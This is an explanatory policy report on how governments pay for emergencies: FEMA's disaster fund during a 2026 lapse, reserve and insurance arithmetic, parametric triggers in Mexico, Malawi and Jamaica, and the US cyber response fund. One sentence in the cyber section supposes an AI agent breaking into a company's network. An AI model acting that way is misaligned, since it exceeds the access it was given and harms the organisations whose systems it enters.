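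On 22 February the department restricted disaster spending, and Noem said FEMA would scale back to the bare minimum needed to save lives. The fund still held about three times the usual threshold. FEMA had announced no restrictions during a 42-day lapse the previous autumn, even though the fund held slightly less when that lapse began. The February measures also went further than earlier rationing, according to a footnote in the Congressional Research Service's report. However, E&E News' *FEMA allots $5B in disaster aid* reports that FEMA released $5 billion in aid four days after Noem's announcement.

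On 29 April, with the balance below $3 billion, FEMA (2026) announced immediate needs funding, which it had never done before during a lapse in its budget. It blamed Democrats for refusing to fund the department. Wildfires were burning in Georgia, and the hurricane season was a month away. A FEMA official told CBS News that repayments for pandemic costs, many of them owed to rural hospitals, would stop. The fund was also paying the salaries of about 10,000 staff, at $300 million to $400 million a month. In Brantley County, Georgia, people who had lost property in the fires were waiting to learn whether more federal help would come, according to News4JAX's *FEMA funding restored after shutdown ends as wildfires burn in Georgia* (2026).

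The House passed a funding bill by voice vote the next day. *Congress OKs FEMA funding bill after record lapse* (Picon, 2026) reported that it would refill the fund and end the restrictions on repayments. The bill became law on 30 April, after a 75-day lapse. The White House budget office's schedule, reproduced in OpenOMB's *Disaster Relief Fund*, shows $26.4 billion of new money. With carried-over and recovered money, the fund had $47.5 billion to use over the whole fiscal year.

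The lapse stopped the fund from being refilled, as FEMA said, but it does not explain the whole fall. The fund fell by a little under $7 billion, according to the published balances, and the single release in February would account for most of that. Paying those bills may well have been right, since states and towns had waited a long time for such money, but it left less for a new disaster.

The carried-over balance worked as a reserve should, keeping FEMA running for ten weeks without a budget. FEMA was also lucky with the timing, because the same political dispute in September could have stopped far more of its work than repairs. In October and November 2024, the fund's balance fell by more than $18 billion, nearly twice what FEMA had when the 2026 lapse began.

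FEMA was approving large recovery payments again by the autumn. In November it approved more than $1.4 billion for 48 states, several territories and Native American reservations, according to Report's *US approves disaster recovery funding across 48 states* (2026). More than $45 million of this was for Puerto Rico's recovery from Hurricane Maria, which struck in 2017.

### Three other ways to fill a fund

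Other funds differ mainly in who pays into them and whether an official can begin spending without approval. The table gives a recent or representative size for each.

| Fund | Source and refill | Release | Speed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster Relief Fund | Yearly and extra votes by Congress | Presidential declaration, then FEMA approval | Days for urgent help, often years for rebuilding | $47.5 billion for fiscal year 2026 |
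| Public Health Emergency Fund | Votes by Congress, rarely held | Health secretary | Fast on paper | $57,000 in 2016 |
| Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund | Yearly and extra votes by Congress | Health secretary | Days | $560.5 million in May 2023 |
| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Oil tax, fines, interest and recovered costs | A spill or serious threat of one | Hours | Over $5 billion by the late 2010s |
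| UN Central Emergency Response Fund | Voluntary gifts, mostly from governments | UN emergency relief coordinator | Hours to days | About $600 million a year in the early 2020s |

The two American health funds have similar powers but have been funded very differently. Congress widened the permitted uses of the older one in 2019 without adding money to it. It gave the newer one $50 million in its first year and $85 million in its second. When COVID-19 appeared, the health secretary could therefore draw on up to $105 million immediately, about six weeks before Congress passed its first emergency package, worth $8.3 billion.

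That $105 million was tiny compared with the pandemic's eventual cost, but it paid for the first weeks, a gap that officials could not fill during Zika. Even the 2023 balance would have covered only about half of what Congress finally approved for Zika. A fund of this size gives Congress time to act, but it should not be relied on for more.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund relies much less on that vote. Congress created it in 1986 and authorized its use in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Oil companies pay into it through a tax on each barrel, most recently nine cents. The official in charge of a spill, from the Coast Guard at sea or the Environmental Protection Agency inland, can open an account and hire clean-up crews without a presidential declaration and before liability is settled.

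The law makes $50 million a year available for this first response without a new vote, and unspent money carries over. If that money runs short, the Coast Guard can advance up to $100 million more from the main fund. The government then bills the polluter. A company's liability is normally capped, but the cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules. The fund absorbs the cost if nobody can identify the polluter or the polluter cannot pay.

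The arrangement works well for ordinary spills, but by June 2010 the response to the largest one, the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, had nearly used up the emergency money, even though BP was paying large sums itself. Congress had to pass a law allowing repeated advances. The tax has also lapsed, from 1995 to 2006 and again throughout 2019, and the law then set it to expire at the end of 2025. A large accumulated balance can cover such gaps for a while, which is an advantage over a fund that starts each year nearly empty.

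Contributions to the UN Central Emergency Response Fund are voluntary. The General Assembly set it up in its present form in 2005 so that relief agencies would not have to wait for donors to answer an appeal. Governments give in advance, and UN agencies in the affected country apply through the senior UN official there. The emergency relief coordinator in New York can approve a grant without consulting the donors again. About two-thirds of the grants go to sudden or worsening crises, and the rest go to long-running ones that donors have neglected.

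The UN fund releases money quickly but has no secure way to refill. In 2016 the General Assembly set a target of $1 billion a year. The fund had not reached it by the end of 2024, and the most it had raised in a year was about $830 million, in 2019. A few governments, mostly European, provide most of the money, so budget cuts by some of them can shrink the fund and other aid at the same time.

### Does ready money weaken prevention?

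A standing fund adds only a little to moral hazard, economists' term for people taking less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Their worry is reasonable, since a mayor who expects Washington to cover three-quarters of the repair bill has less reason to refuse permission for houses on a flood plain. But the mayor would expect relief even without a standing fund, because Congress has usually voted for it after large disasters.

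Prevention has suffered in the American fund because it competes with relief for the same money. A 2018 law set aside a share of disaster spending, which FEMA estimated at 6 percent, for prevention grants. In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending the grant programme. When FEMA rations the fund, it stops prevention grants early on. It has also noted in its reports since 2021 that it could use the set-aside for urgent relief if the rest of the major disasters money ran out, though it had never done so. In its schedule for fiscal year 2026, the budget office allowed about $860 million for these grants and held $4.2 billion over until 2027. Some prevention work continued, and in November FEMA approved $383 million for projects to reduce future risks.

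Because officials had no usable reserve during the Zika epidemic, they took money from state preparedness grants. People who object that reserves discourage precaution would expect nearly the opposite. The oil fund partly meets their objection because a company that spills oil can expect a bill, but the incentive to avoid a spill is weaker when its cost would exceed the company's liability ceiling.

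### Does it get diverted?

The evidence for diversion is stronger. In 2020 the Trump administration used about $42 billion from the Disaster Relief Fund for extra unemployment payments during the pandemic, more than half of that year's commitments for major disasters. The pandemic was a declared disaster, so this use arguably fell within the fund's purpose. That is harder to argue for the $155 million that the Department of Homeland Security moved from the fund to immigration enforcement in 2019.

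Staff can be diverted as well as money. An investigation by House Transportation Committee Democrats concluded that the department had sent employees paid from the fund to work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, in apparent breach of the disaster law. This is one party's account of its opponents' conduct, but the weakness in spending rules is real, because an official can take away the people the fund pays for without touching its balance.

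Diverting money from its intended purpose sometimes helps. During the 2026 lapse, the department paid its staff from a $10 billion border-support account, and it had committed about $8.6 billion this way across that fiscal year's lapses. A strict rule against diversion would have prevented this. Congress also takes money from the oil fund each year for agencies' regular work on oil pollution, which is at least close to the fund's purpose.

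The cost of rebuilding after old disasters explains more of FEMA's repeated shortages than any of these diversions. The oil fund offers a partial remedy, because it keeps money for the first response separate from the larger sum that pays claims. FEMA's $3 billion threshold is an informal version of this, but officials can let the balance fall below it, as they did in 2026. A separate account for new disasters would stop old bills from using up the money for the next hurricane. Congress would also have to decide openly how much of the rebuilding to fund, though the rebuilding itself would cost just as much.

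## How much to set aside, and when to insure instead

Whoever creates a separate account for new emergencies has to decide how much to put in it. Suppose emergencies of one kind arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and responding to each one costs C. If λ is 0.2, or one emergency every five years on average, and C is $300 million, then in the long run these emergencies cost λC = 0.2 × $300 million = $60 million a year. A finance ministry might therefore decide to pay $60 million a year into a reserve fund.

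A fund that starts empty then needs C ÷ λC = 1/λ years to hold C, which is five years here. The chance of no emergency in t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Over the 1/λ years it takes to fill the fund, that chance is 1/e, or about 37 percent. The chance that an emergency comes before the fund holds C is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

The chance that the fund will fall short does not depend on the rate λ. If the emergency happens once in 50 years, the ministry has ten times as long to save but pays in a tenth as much each year, so the chance is still 63 percent.

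A part-filled fund is still useful, since on average it holds about $190 million of the $300 million when the first emergency comes. But there is an 18 percent chance of an emergency in the first year, when the fund holds $60 million at most. Starting with the full $300 million protects against the first emergency only, because the response empties the fund and it has to be filled again from nothing. Refilling the fund quickly after an emergency therefore matters more than saving steadily beforehand. Doubling the yearly payments cuts the chance that an emergency comes before the fund is full from 63 to 39 percent. To get that chance below 10 percent, the ministry would have to pay in about ten times the long-run average, which means refilling the fund within six months.

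### When cash is worth holding

Idle money has a cost, because the government could have used it to repay debt or build a hospital. Let r be the yearly cost of holding each dollar, minus any interest it earns. At r = 3 percent, holding a reserve of C = $300 million costs rC = $9 million a year.

In return, the government does not have to wait for money, as it had to with Zika. Let D be the extra damage such a delay would do in one emergency. A full reserve then saves λD a year on average, and is worth holding if λD is greater than rC. The break-even value of D is rC ÷ λ.

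| | One emergency in 5 years (λ = 0.2) | One emergency in 50 years (λ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost, λC | $60 million | $6 million |
| Years to fill the fund at that rate | 5 | 50 |
| Chance of an emergency before it is full | 63% | 63% |
| Yearly cost of holding C at r = 3% | $9 million | $9 million |
| Break-even damage from delay, D | $45 million | $450 million |

For the more frequent emergency, a cash reserve pays for itself if delay would add damage worth 15 percent of the cost of the response. For the rarer emergency, the added damage has to exceed the full cost of the response. An epidemic can meet that test because people infected one week infect others the next, but delaying repairs to a damaged town hall almost never does that much harm.

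This is a reason to apply the rule separately to parts of the $300 million. The first $50 million might pay for rescue teams, laboratory tests and clean water, where a month's delay is disastrous, and the last $50 million for resurfacing roads. For a once-in-50-years emergency, a government could sensibly hold the first $50 million in cash but not the last.

Holding cash is also easier to justify when one fund covers several kinds of emergency. Ten unrelated emergencies that each happen once in 50 years have a combined rate of 0.2 a year, so the break-even damage falls back to $45 million if the same money would be useful in all of them. Legislatures tend to prefer narrow funds, which they find easier to control, but a narrow fund for a very rare event will nearly always look like a waste of money.

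### Why governments combine reserves, credit and insurance

If holding cash costs 3 percent a year, a government that keeps a reserve for a once-in-five-years emergency pays 15 cents in holding costs for every dollar it eventually spends. For a once-in-50-years emergency, it pays $1.50. Insurance premiums, by contrast, are lower for rarer events because the insurer expects to pay out less often.

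Insurers charge more than the average payout. If they charge m times as much, insuring C costs (m − 1)λC a year more than it pays back on average, while holding C in cash costs rC a year. Insurance is therefore cheaper when λ is below r ÷ (m − 1). With r at 3 percent and m at 1.5, it is cheaper for events that happen less than about once in 17 years. However, m is usually higher for the rarest events, where insurers are least sure of the odds, so the advantage of insurance is smaller than it would be if m were constant.

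A line of credit agreed in advance suits the cases in between. It costs little until the government draws on it, but the government then has to repay the loan while recovering from a disaster.

*Risk layering* means paying for small, frequent losses from reserves and for larger, rarer ones from credit or insurance. The Financial Protection Forum's *Risk Layering Explained* (2025) recommends it mainly for the urgent costs of the first weeks, since governments can often pay for rebuilding more cheaply through taxes and ordinary borrowing. Clarke, Mahul and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sovereign Disaster Risk Finance Strategies*, compare possible combinations for an imaginary small island state to find the one that costs its economy least.

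Jamaica insures its top layer with a *catastrophe bond*. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes the latest one, for which investors lent $200 million in May 2026 to cover four hurricane seasons. The investors receive interest that includes a margin of 6.75 percent a year for the risk, and Jamaica pays the World Bank a premium for the cover. If a severe enough storm crosses the covered area in that time, Jamaica receives between 30 and 100 percent of the $200 million, depending on the storm's strength. Otherwise, the investors get it all back. Because they hand over the money in advance, Jamaica doesn't have to collect it from a struggling insurer after a storm.

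The World Bank puts the expected loss to investors at 2.48 percent a year. At the published margin, Jamaica's cover costs about $13.5 million a year and pays back about $5 million on average, a net cost of $8.5 million. Holding $200 million in cash at r = 3 percent would cost $6 million a year. Cash looks cheaper unless r is above roughly 4.3 percent. An r that high is quite possible for a country with debts to repay and flood defences to build.

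But Jamaica would first have to find the $200 million. If it saved $13.5 million a year instead of buying the bond, it would need almost 15 years. The World Bank puts the chance of a storm that triggers at least a partial payout at 3.86 percent a year, so there is about a 44 percent chance that one would arrive before the fund was full. A future government might also spend the savings on something else.

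### When nobody knows the rate

All of this depends on λ, which is usually a guess for rare events. Suppose a kind of emergency has not happened in 20 years. Its rate could be 0.01 a year, or as high as 0.15, which would still leave a 5 percent chance of 20 quiet years. With C at $300 million and r at 3 percent, the break-even damage from delay is $900 million at the lower rate and $60 million at the higher one. Two sensible officials could therefore reach opposite conclusions about holding cash from the same record.

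The rate may also change, as it did for FEMA. A fund whose contributions were based on the rate of American catastrophes in the mid-2010s would have received a quarter of what it needed in the early 2020s.

Emergencies can also cluster, but the 63 percent figure assumes they are independent. Mexico had major earthquakes on 7 and 19 September 2017, and a fund emptied by the first would have had nothing for the second.

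Finally, C varies, and an average hides the years that matter most. Mexico's yearly disaster spending since 2000 has ranged from under 1 billion pesos to nearly 60 billion, according to *Fondo de Desastres Naturales* (2025), a slide deck presenting the case against the country's former disaster fund.

Insurers share this ignorance and charge buyers for it. In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) note that premiums may include an extra buffer when nobody can model how often a trigger will be met. Catastrophe bonds for AI would have the same problem. A mistaken λ matters less for credit agreed in advance, since the government pays most of the cost only if it uses the credit. When the rate is very uncertain, a modest reserve that suits many emergencies, backed by credit, is probably safer than a large fund or an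 expensive policy built around one estimate.

### Parametric triggers and basis risk

Ordinary insurance pays for losses after the insured party submits proof and an assessor checks it, and the two sides may argue over the amount. A *parametric trigger* replaces the assessment with a measured quantity, such as wind speed or rainfall. Madhav and colleagues put the typical wait for payment at days or weeks with a parametric trigger, and months or even years with ordinary insurance.

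This speed comes with *basis risk*, the chance that the policy pays when there is no loss, or does not pay when there is one. A lower threshold means fewer missed disasters but more unnecessary payouts and a higher premium. Adding conditions can prevent unnecessary payouts, but it also raises the chance of missing a real disaster.

Madhav and colleagues want triggers to be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. They also warn against designing a trigger around the most recent disaster. A trigger that meets all these standards can still fail to track the damage closely enough.

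### A rainfall threshold in Mexico

Mexico created its disaster fund, FONDEN, in 1996 to repair public infrastructure and the homes of poor families. About $800 million a year from the federal budget and reserves paid for ordinary disasters, a $400 million insurance policy covered yearly payouts above $1 billion, and catastrophe bonds covered certain large storms and earthquakes.

From 2004, a municipality hit by heavy rain could qualify if rainfall at its weather station reached a set threshold. For a September storm, the day had to be wetter than the wettest day in nine out of ten past Septembers. State governors sent in lists of affected places, the national water agency checked the readings, and the interior ministry issued a declaration. Inspectors then visited and priced the repairs. Because the amount depended on the damage they found, a town that qualified on rainfall but had no damage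 would have received little or nothing.

Two towns on either side of the rainfall threshold could have almost the same storm but receive very different help. *Insuring Growth* (de Janvry, del Valle and Sadoulet, 2016) uses this to measure the fund's effect, comparing places that narrowly qualified with places that narrowly missed. It estimates economic activity from the brightness of night lights in satellite images. Some places below the threshold could still qualify under separate rules for floods or tropical storms, so the paper divides the difference in brightness by the difference in the chance of receiving money.

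They estimated that access to the fund raised local economic activity by 2 to 4 percent in the year after a disaster, and that the benefits were 1.52 to 2.89 times the cost. The effect peaked after 15 months, and then places without access began to catch up. In a later version, *Rules for Recovery* (2020), del Valle, de Janvry and Sadoulet found that eligible municipalities were 6 percent brighter at night for a year, and that the rules helped protect the money from political abuse.

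The fund also seems to have saved lives. Using the same threshold, del Valle's *Saving Lives with Pre-arranged Disaster Aid* estimates that eight months after a disaster, eligible places had 0.81 fewer deaths a year per 1,000 people than ineligible ones. The gains were concentrated among people over 50 and in places that already had clinics, which suggests that quick repairs let patients reach their doctors again.

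This evidence is unusually strong, but it covers places near the threshold rather than the worst disasters. It also measures the combined effect of money, rules and inspections, so we cannot tell how much came from automatic eligibility alone. The towns that narrowly missed out had almost as much rain but recovered more slowly, which is an example of basis risk.

Mexico abolished the fund anyway. An April 2020 decree ordered its closure, and a November decree barred new commitments from 1 January 2021, according to the ASF, the federal auditor. The Government of Mexico's *Programa de Fondo de Desastres Naturales* (2023) reports that the remaining 25 billion pesos went to the Treasury. Del Valle writes that the government diverted the fund's money to pandemic relief.

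The 2025 slide deck gives other reasons: an official procedure that takes 42 working days, medical supplies bought at up to 375 percent above a fair price, and 215.5 million pesos that the outgoing governor of Tabasco used to cover a state deficit. The complaint about speed is partly justified. In del Valle's sample, half the payments began within 38 days of the disaster, but the average was 75 days, so some places waited a very long time.

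Most of the alleged abuses, however, happened after the money had been released. A rainfall threshold can keep a minister from favouring an ally's town, but contractors can still overcharge for the work. Better auditing would have addressed overcharging more directly than abolishing the fund. Mexico now pays for disasters mainly through an ordinary budget programme controlled by the finance ministry. In 2023 it still had disaster insurance and a $485 million catastrophe bond, so it had given up the fund but kept the layer of insurance above it.

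### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after money to fight the West African Ebola epidemic had arrived too slowly. From July 2017 the facility could pay poor countries up to $425 million of insurance money, raised through catastrophe bonds and similar contracts with insurers. It also had a smaller pot of cash that a committee could release. Australia, Germany, Japan and the World Bank's own fund for poor countries financed the facility.

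The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions a coronavirus outbreak had to meet before the insurance would pay. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. The developing countries the facility counted had to have 250 cases and 250 deaths, and at least two countries had to have 20 deaths each. Confirmed cases had to exceed 20 percent of the total, and the total had to be growing exponentially.

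A test in early April 2020 failed, according to Gulf Times, but on 17 April an independent firm reported that the outbreak had met every condition. The American health secretary had opened the 2018 health fund at his own discretion 12 weeks earlier. After the firm's report, the World Bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and it finished transferring the money on 30 September. Artemis, a news service for the catastrophe bond market, reported that investors in the riskier class of bonds lost everything, while those in the safer class lost a sixth of their money because much less than half of that class's cover was available for a coronavirus.

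The growth condition caused much of the trouble. In *The future of pandemic financing*, Meenan explains that it required new cases to accelerate over 12 weeks, and the calculation took two more. If reported cases had followed a slightly different path, the bonds might not have paid at all. Meenan thinks designers may have added the condition to make payouts rarer and premiums lower, and doubts that investors asked for it. Madhav and colleagues think it was more likely meant to reassure investors wary of an unfamiliar product. Either way, it delayed the trigger and made it harder for outsiders to check.

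Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the poor countries received almost twice that, so the facility was not a bad purchase of insurance. But its payout conditions were not met until the outbreak was unmistakable, when a small sum could no longer contain it. At that point the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62 percent of the world total, but Meenan points out that those cases came from 59 countries. The spread between countries had given a much earlier warning than the deaths.

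The insurance had already failed to pay for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. A payout could start at 250 deaths, but a World Bank official told Strohecker, a Reuters journalist, that the bonds covered outbreaks that crossed borders, and this one stayed almost entirely in one country. Madhav and colleagues argue that critics should have criticised the decision to cover only international outbreaks, rather than the formula. That is a fair defence of the people who wrote the formula, but the distinction would not have helped a clinic that needed the money. The facility's cash pot did provide $50 million for this outbreak, because its release depended on a committee's judgement rather than an automatic trigger. The World Bank let the insurance expire in July 2020.

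### A disputed drought in Malawi

Malawi's drought insurance failed because of an error in its model. The government paid African Risk Capacity, an African Union insurance scheme, a $4.7 million premium for the 2015/16 growing season, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*. The rains then failed, and in April 2016 the government declared a national emergency. About 6.7 million people lacked secure access to food. But the scheme's computer model, which estimated the effects of drought from the weather and assumptions about farming, initially calculated that no payout was due.

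The government disputed the result. The insurer's modellers rechecked it and found that farmers had switched to a different type of crop from the one the model assumed, as Artemis' *African Risk Capacity in $8m parametric insurance payout to Malawi* reported. Under the corrected model, Malawi was owed $8.1 million. The insurer announced the payment on 14 November, seven months after the emergency declaration, but still had to approve a plan for spending it, according to Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for drought after risk model is recalibrated*.

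ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience* calls the insurance an experiment that failed Malawi and blames defects in the model, its data and the process for deciding payouts. KfW, Germany's state development bank and a supporter of the scheme, described the episode as a successful test. The payout was larger than that year's premium, but it came to about $1.20 for each person without secure food and took months to arrive, even though speed had been the main reason for buying this kind of cover.

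The correction was clearly right to make, but it needed human judgement, which weakens the idea of a purely automatic trigger. If a buyer can reopen the model after every disappointing result, insurers will charge for that possibility, and payouts will again depend on negotiation. It would be better to check each season what farmers have planted than to argue about it after the harvest fails.

Malawi bought drought cover from the same scheme again and received $11.2 million in August 2024, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought disaster* (2024). This payout also came months after the government had declared a disaster.

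### Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa, a storm of the highest category, hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Jamaica had a $150 million catastrophe bond from 2024, which paid investors 7 percent above American money market rates, according to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb ‘Black Swan’ Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025). An outside firm checked the storm's path and central pressure, using readings from the US National Hurricane Center, and concluded that Jamaica should receive the full amount, as the World Bank (2025) announced. Lower central pressure generally means a stronger storm, and no Jamaican official could influence the reading. The check took nine days, and the money arrived on 1 December.

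Jamaica had other sources of money besides the bond. The Caribbean's shared insurance facility paid $70.8 million for the cyclone and $21.1 million under a separate policy for heavy rain. Jamaica could also borrow up to $84 million from the World Bank and $300 million from the Inter-American Development Bank under agreements made before the storm. According to a later World Bank account (2025), the prime minister said the country could draw on up to $1.5 billion in total, including savings and other sources. The bond and the facility's payouts together provided about a sixth of that.

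The rainfall policy shows how layers can reduce basis risk. A slow storm with fairly high central pressure can still cause severe floods, and a bond based on pressure alone would pay little or nothing for them. Buying two policies that use different measurements makes it less likely that both will fail to pay for the same disaster. If both do fail, savings and credit are still available.

The World Bank calls Jamaica's arrangements proven, though it helped design them and arranged the bond. Hurricane Melissa was also an easy test for a trigger based on air pressure, because the storm had clearly done serious damage. A moderate storm near the threshold would be a harder test. Still, Jamaica received the money in weeks rather than months.

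Insurance also has to be replenished after it pays out. The full payout ended the 2024 bond, and Jamaica had no catastrophe bond until it bought another in May 2026, just before the new hurricane season. Twenty-five investors took part, compared with 15 in 2024, and they accepted a slightly lower margin. A country that pays its premiums and has credible storm data can apparently buy cover again soon after a full payout.

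### When an official should decide

An automatic trigger works best when an independent body can quickly measure something that closely follows the damage. Hurricanes meet this condition well, but new epidemics do not, because the figures come from health services that the outbreak is overwhelming. As Madhav and colleagues point out, the countries that most need the money may also lack the laboratories to confirm the cases that would release it. An official, unlike an automatic trigger, can act on one alarming report, before there are enough cases to show a trend.

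Officials' decisions can also be political, as with India's election-year relief, or slow, as with FEMA's approvals. FONDEN limited political influence by using a rainfall reading to determine who qualified, though inspectors still decided the amount. This approach suits disasters that are easy to detect but whose damage is hard to estimate.

Gavi, an international vaccine organisation, tried a different compromise in June 2024, when it launched a $500 million fund that can release money within days of the declaration of a pandemic or an international health emergency. A committee makes the final decision. This trigger can work even for a disease that nobody has modelled. But Madhav and colleagues warn that tying money to a declaration may make officials more or less willing to make one, particularly if their own agency would receive some of the money.

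Another option is a rule that guarantees a minimum payment, which officials can add to but not withhold. The World Bank's cash pot partly served this purpose for Ebola. Madhav and colleagues recommend written criteria for such a pot, so that countries can predict payment decisions.

A trigger's strictness should also depend on whose money it releases. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose their principal if a false alarm triggers it, so they have good reason to insist on a demanding test. A government loses much less when it opens its own reserve by mistake, because officials can return whatever they have not spent. Governments can therefore open their reserves on weak early evidence and use strict tests only for the insured layers above.

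## A power and a fund in one law: cyber incidents

The United States sets a demanding test for drawing on even a small reserve after a cyberattack. In November 2021, as part of a large infrastructure law, Congress gave the homeland security secretary the power to declare a "significant incident" and created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to pay for the response. Congress provided about $20 million a year for five years. By the end of September 2025, officials had not spent any of it.

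Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, had introduced the idea as a separate bill in April 2021. Two weeks later the Colonial Pipeline Company discovered that criminals had attacked it with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Fuel shortages followed. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Response and Recovery Act* (2022) cites this attack and another on the meat company JBS. It argues that the Department of Homeland Security could already advise victims but needed more authority and money to do so properly.

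### What it takes to make a declaration

The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, sets two tests. The secretary must first find that a specific significant incident has happened or is about to. A significant incident is an incident, or a group of related incidents, that causes or is likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Attacks on national security systems and on certain other military and intelligence systems don't count.

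This first test is fairly easy to meet, since a large theft of tax records would probably damage public confidence. The law would also cover some AI incidents. Its definition of an incident, borrowed from another statute, includes events that endanger information or computer systems or that break security rules. An AI agent that broke into a company's network would qualify, but the weapons-coaching chatbot that Australia's framework does not cover would probably fall outside this law too.

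The second test is much harder to meet, because the secretary must also find that the resources available without the fund are likely to be insufficient for the incident. An attack can therefore do serious national harm and still not qualify if the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, can deal with it using its normal staff and budget.

The secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, a White House official, but does not need the director's agreement. The law forbids the secretary to delegate the decision, even in advance. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it as often as necessary without a vote in Congress. The secretary must publish the declaration in the Federal Register within 72 hours but must not name the people or companies affected, presumably so that victims are less afraid to ask for help.

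### What a declaration allows

After a declaration, CISA's director coordinates the technical help that federal agencies give to victims, and works with states, companies and the police. The law calls this help "asset response". It includes advising a victim on how to protect its systems, working out whether the attack could spread to other industries or regions, and sharing information.

Help for anyone outside the federal government is meant to be voluntary, according to the U.S. Code. A declaration does not let CISA order a company to disconnect a server. CISA can issue binding emergency directives to civilian federal agencies, but under a different law and without a declaration.

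The main practical effect of a declaration is therefore to release money. CISA can spend it on federal, state, local and tribal bodies and on private companies, with or without asking for repayment. The money can pay specialists to hunt for intruders or analyse malicious software. CISA can also give grants for new hardware, software and contract staff. Recipients must report what they did with the money, which must supplement other government funding, not replace it.

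The secretary must notify Congress immediately, giving the reason for the declaration, how long it is likely to last, who is affected, who carried out the attack if that is known, and why other resources are not enough. A fuller report, due within 180 days, must account for the money and assess what difference the declaration and the fund made. That assessment would be very useful evidence, but the law requires one only after a secretary makes a declaration.

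The secretary can arrange extra help in advance, including standby contracts with private incident responders, and pay for it from the fund. This is the only use of the fund that does not depend on a declaration.

### An untouched balance

Each yearly instalment was $20 million, less $50,000 for the department's inspector general. The money can be used until 30 September 2028. The U.S. Code authorises further instalments after 2026 but, as with the 1983 health fund, authorisation alone provides no money.

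Early on, the White House budget office (OMB) and Congress both asked CISA for a plan for using the fund. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2022) shows that OMB released the first instalment in February 2022 on the understanding that CISA would deliver a final plan of operations by 31 March. According to Plurus Strategies' *Analysis of Cyber Provisions in the Fiscal Year 2022 Omnibus*, that year's main spending law added nothing to the fund, and the accompanying instructions gave CISA 180 days to explain how it would use the money it already had.

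In November 2022 OMB set a stricter condition. The department could not commit the second instalment until five business days after it had submitted the final plan, according to OpenOMB, which suggests that no acceptable plan had arrived by the March deadline. The request for a plan had disappeared from the OpenOMB record for the first instalment by September 2023, and the condition on the second was gone by September 2025, according to OMB (2025). CISA had probably delivered the plan by then, though OMB may have stopped asking for it.

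The U.S. Treasury's *Appropriations, Outlays, and Balances* shows that the first four instalments, totalling $79.8 million, were all unspent on 30 September 2025. Unspent money may already be promised to contractors, but OMB estimated in its records that none of the 2022, 2023 and 2024 instalments had been committed. The final instalment, for 2026, brought the total that Congress had provided to $99.75 million after deducting the inspector general's share.

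These records make it unlikely that a secretary made a declaration before October 2025, since a secretary who had just told Congress that other resources were insufficient would normally go on to spend something. They do not rule out a declaration or spending since then. A search of the Federal Register should show whether a secretary has ever made a declaration, because the law requires the secretary to publish every one.

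### The attacks that passed without it

Several serious attacks left the fund's balance unchanged, although most of them plausibly met the test of demonstrable harm. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a February 2023 ransomware attack on a US Marshals Service network that held sensitive law enforcement information. From May of that year, attackers used a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program whose users included federal agencies, to steal data from many organisations. In 2024, ransomware at Change Healthcare, which processes medical bills, disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country. Investigators also found that year that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telephone companies.

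The second test explains much of this. Federal agencies reported 30,659 security incidents in fiscal year 2022, and OMB reported three of them as major. An agency can get help with an attack without a declaration. It can authorise CISA to search its network. According to GAO, CISA may then send a team to find and remove the intruder or bring in other agencies and private firms, depending on the priority of the case and who is available.

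Even the attacks the Senate committee cited, on Colonial Pipeline and JBS, might not have qualified. Both are large companies that could hire their own responders, and JBS paid its attackers $11 million, more than half of the fund's yearly instalment. The law does not specify whether a victim's own money counts as an available resource. If it counts, the fund would mainly help victims such as towns, small hospitals and rural water companies.

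The Change Healthcare attack left many hospitals with working computers but no income, because their bills were not getting through. The fund can pay for technical help and equipment, but the uses listed in the law do not include replacing lost revenue, so a declaration would have done little for a clinic that could not pay its nurses.

CISA has lost about a third of its employees, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. A secretary may therefore find it easier to meet the second test by arguing that ordinary resources are insufficient. But the smaller staff would also have to run the response, and even with more money, bringing in experienced investigators takes time unless a standby contract already exists.

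### Europe's reserve of responders

The European Union started with standby contracts. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, it pays private security companies in advance to be available for a significant or large-scale attack. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs this Cybersecurity Reserve. In August 2025 the European Commission gave ENISA €36 million to run it for three years. That is €12 million a year, less than the American fund received.

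National cyber authorities in member states, the EU's own institutions and some partner countries can ask for help. The Council of the EU approved Ukraine's inclusion on 15 June 2026, according to Telecompaper's *EU includes Ukraine in Cybersecurity Reserve*. Moldova was already covered (Help Net Security, *Ukraine can now tap EU cyber support during major attacks*, 2026).

If nobody needs the responders during the contract period, the EU can convert their unused hours into work that prepares organisations for future attacks. For example, a team hired to remove intruders might look for weaknesses in a ministry's network instead. American law has no equivalent rule for the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund.

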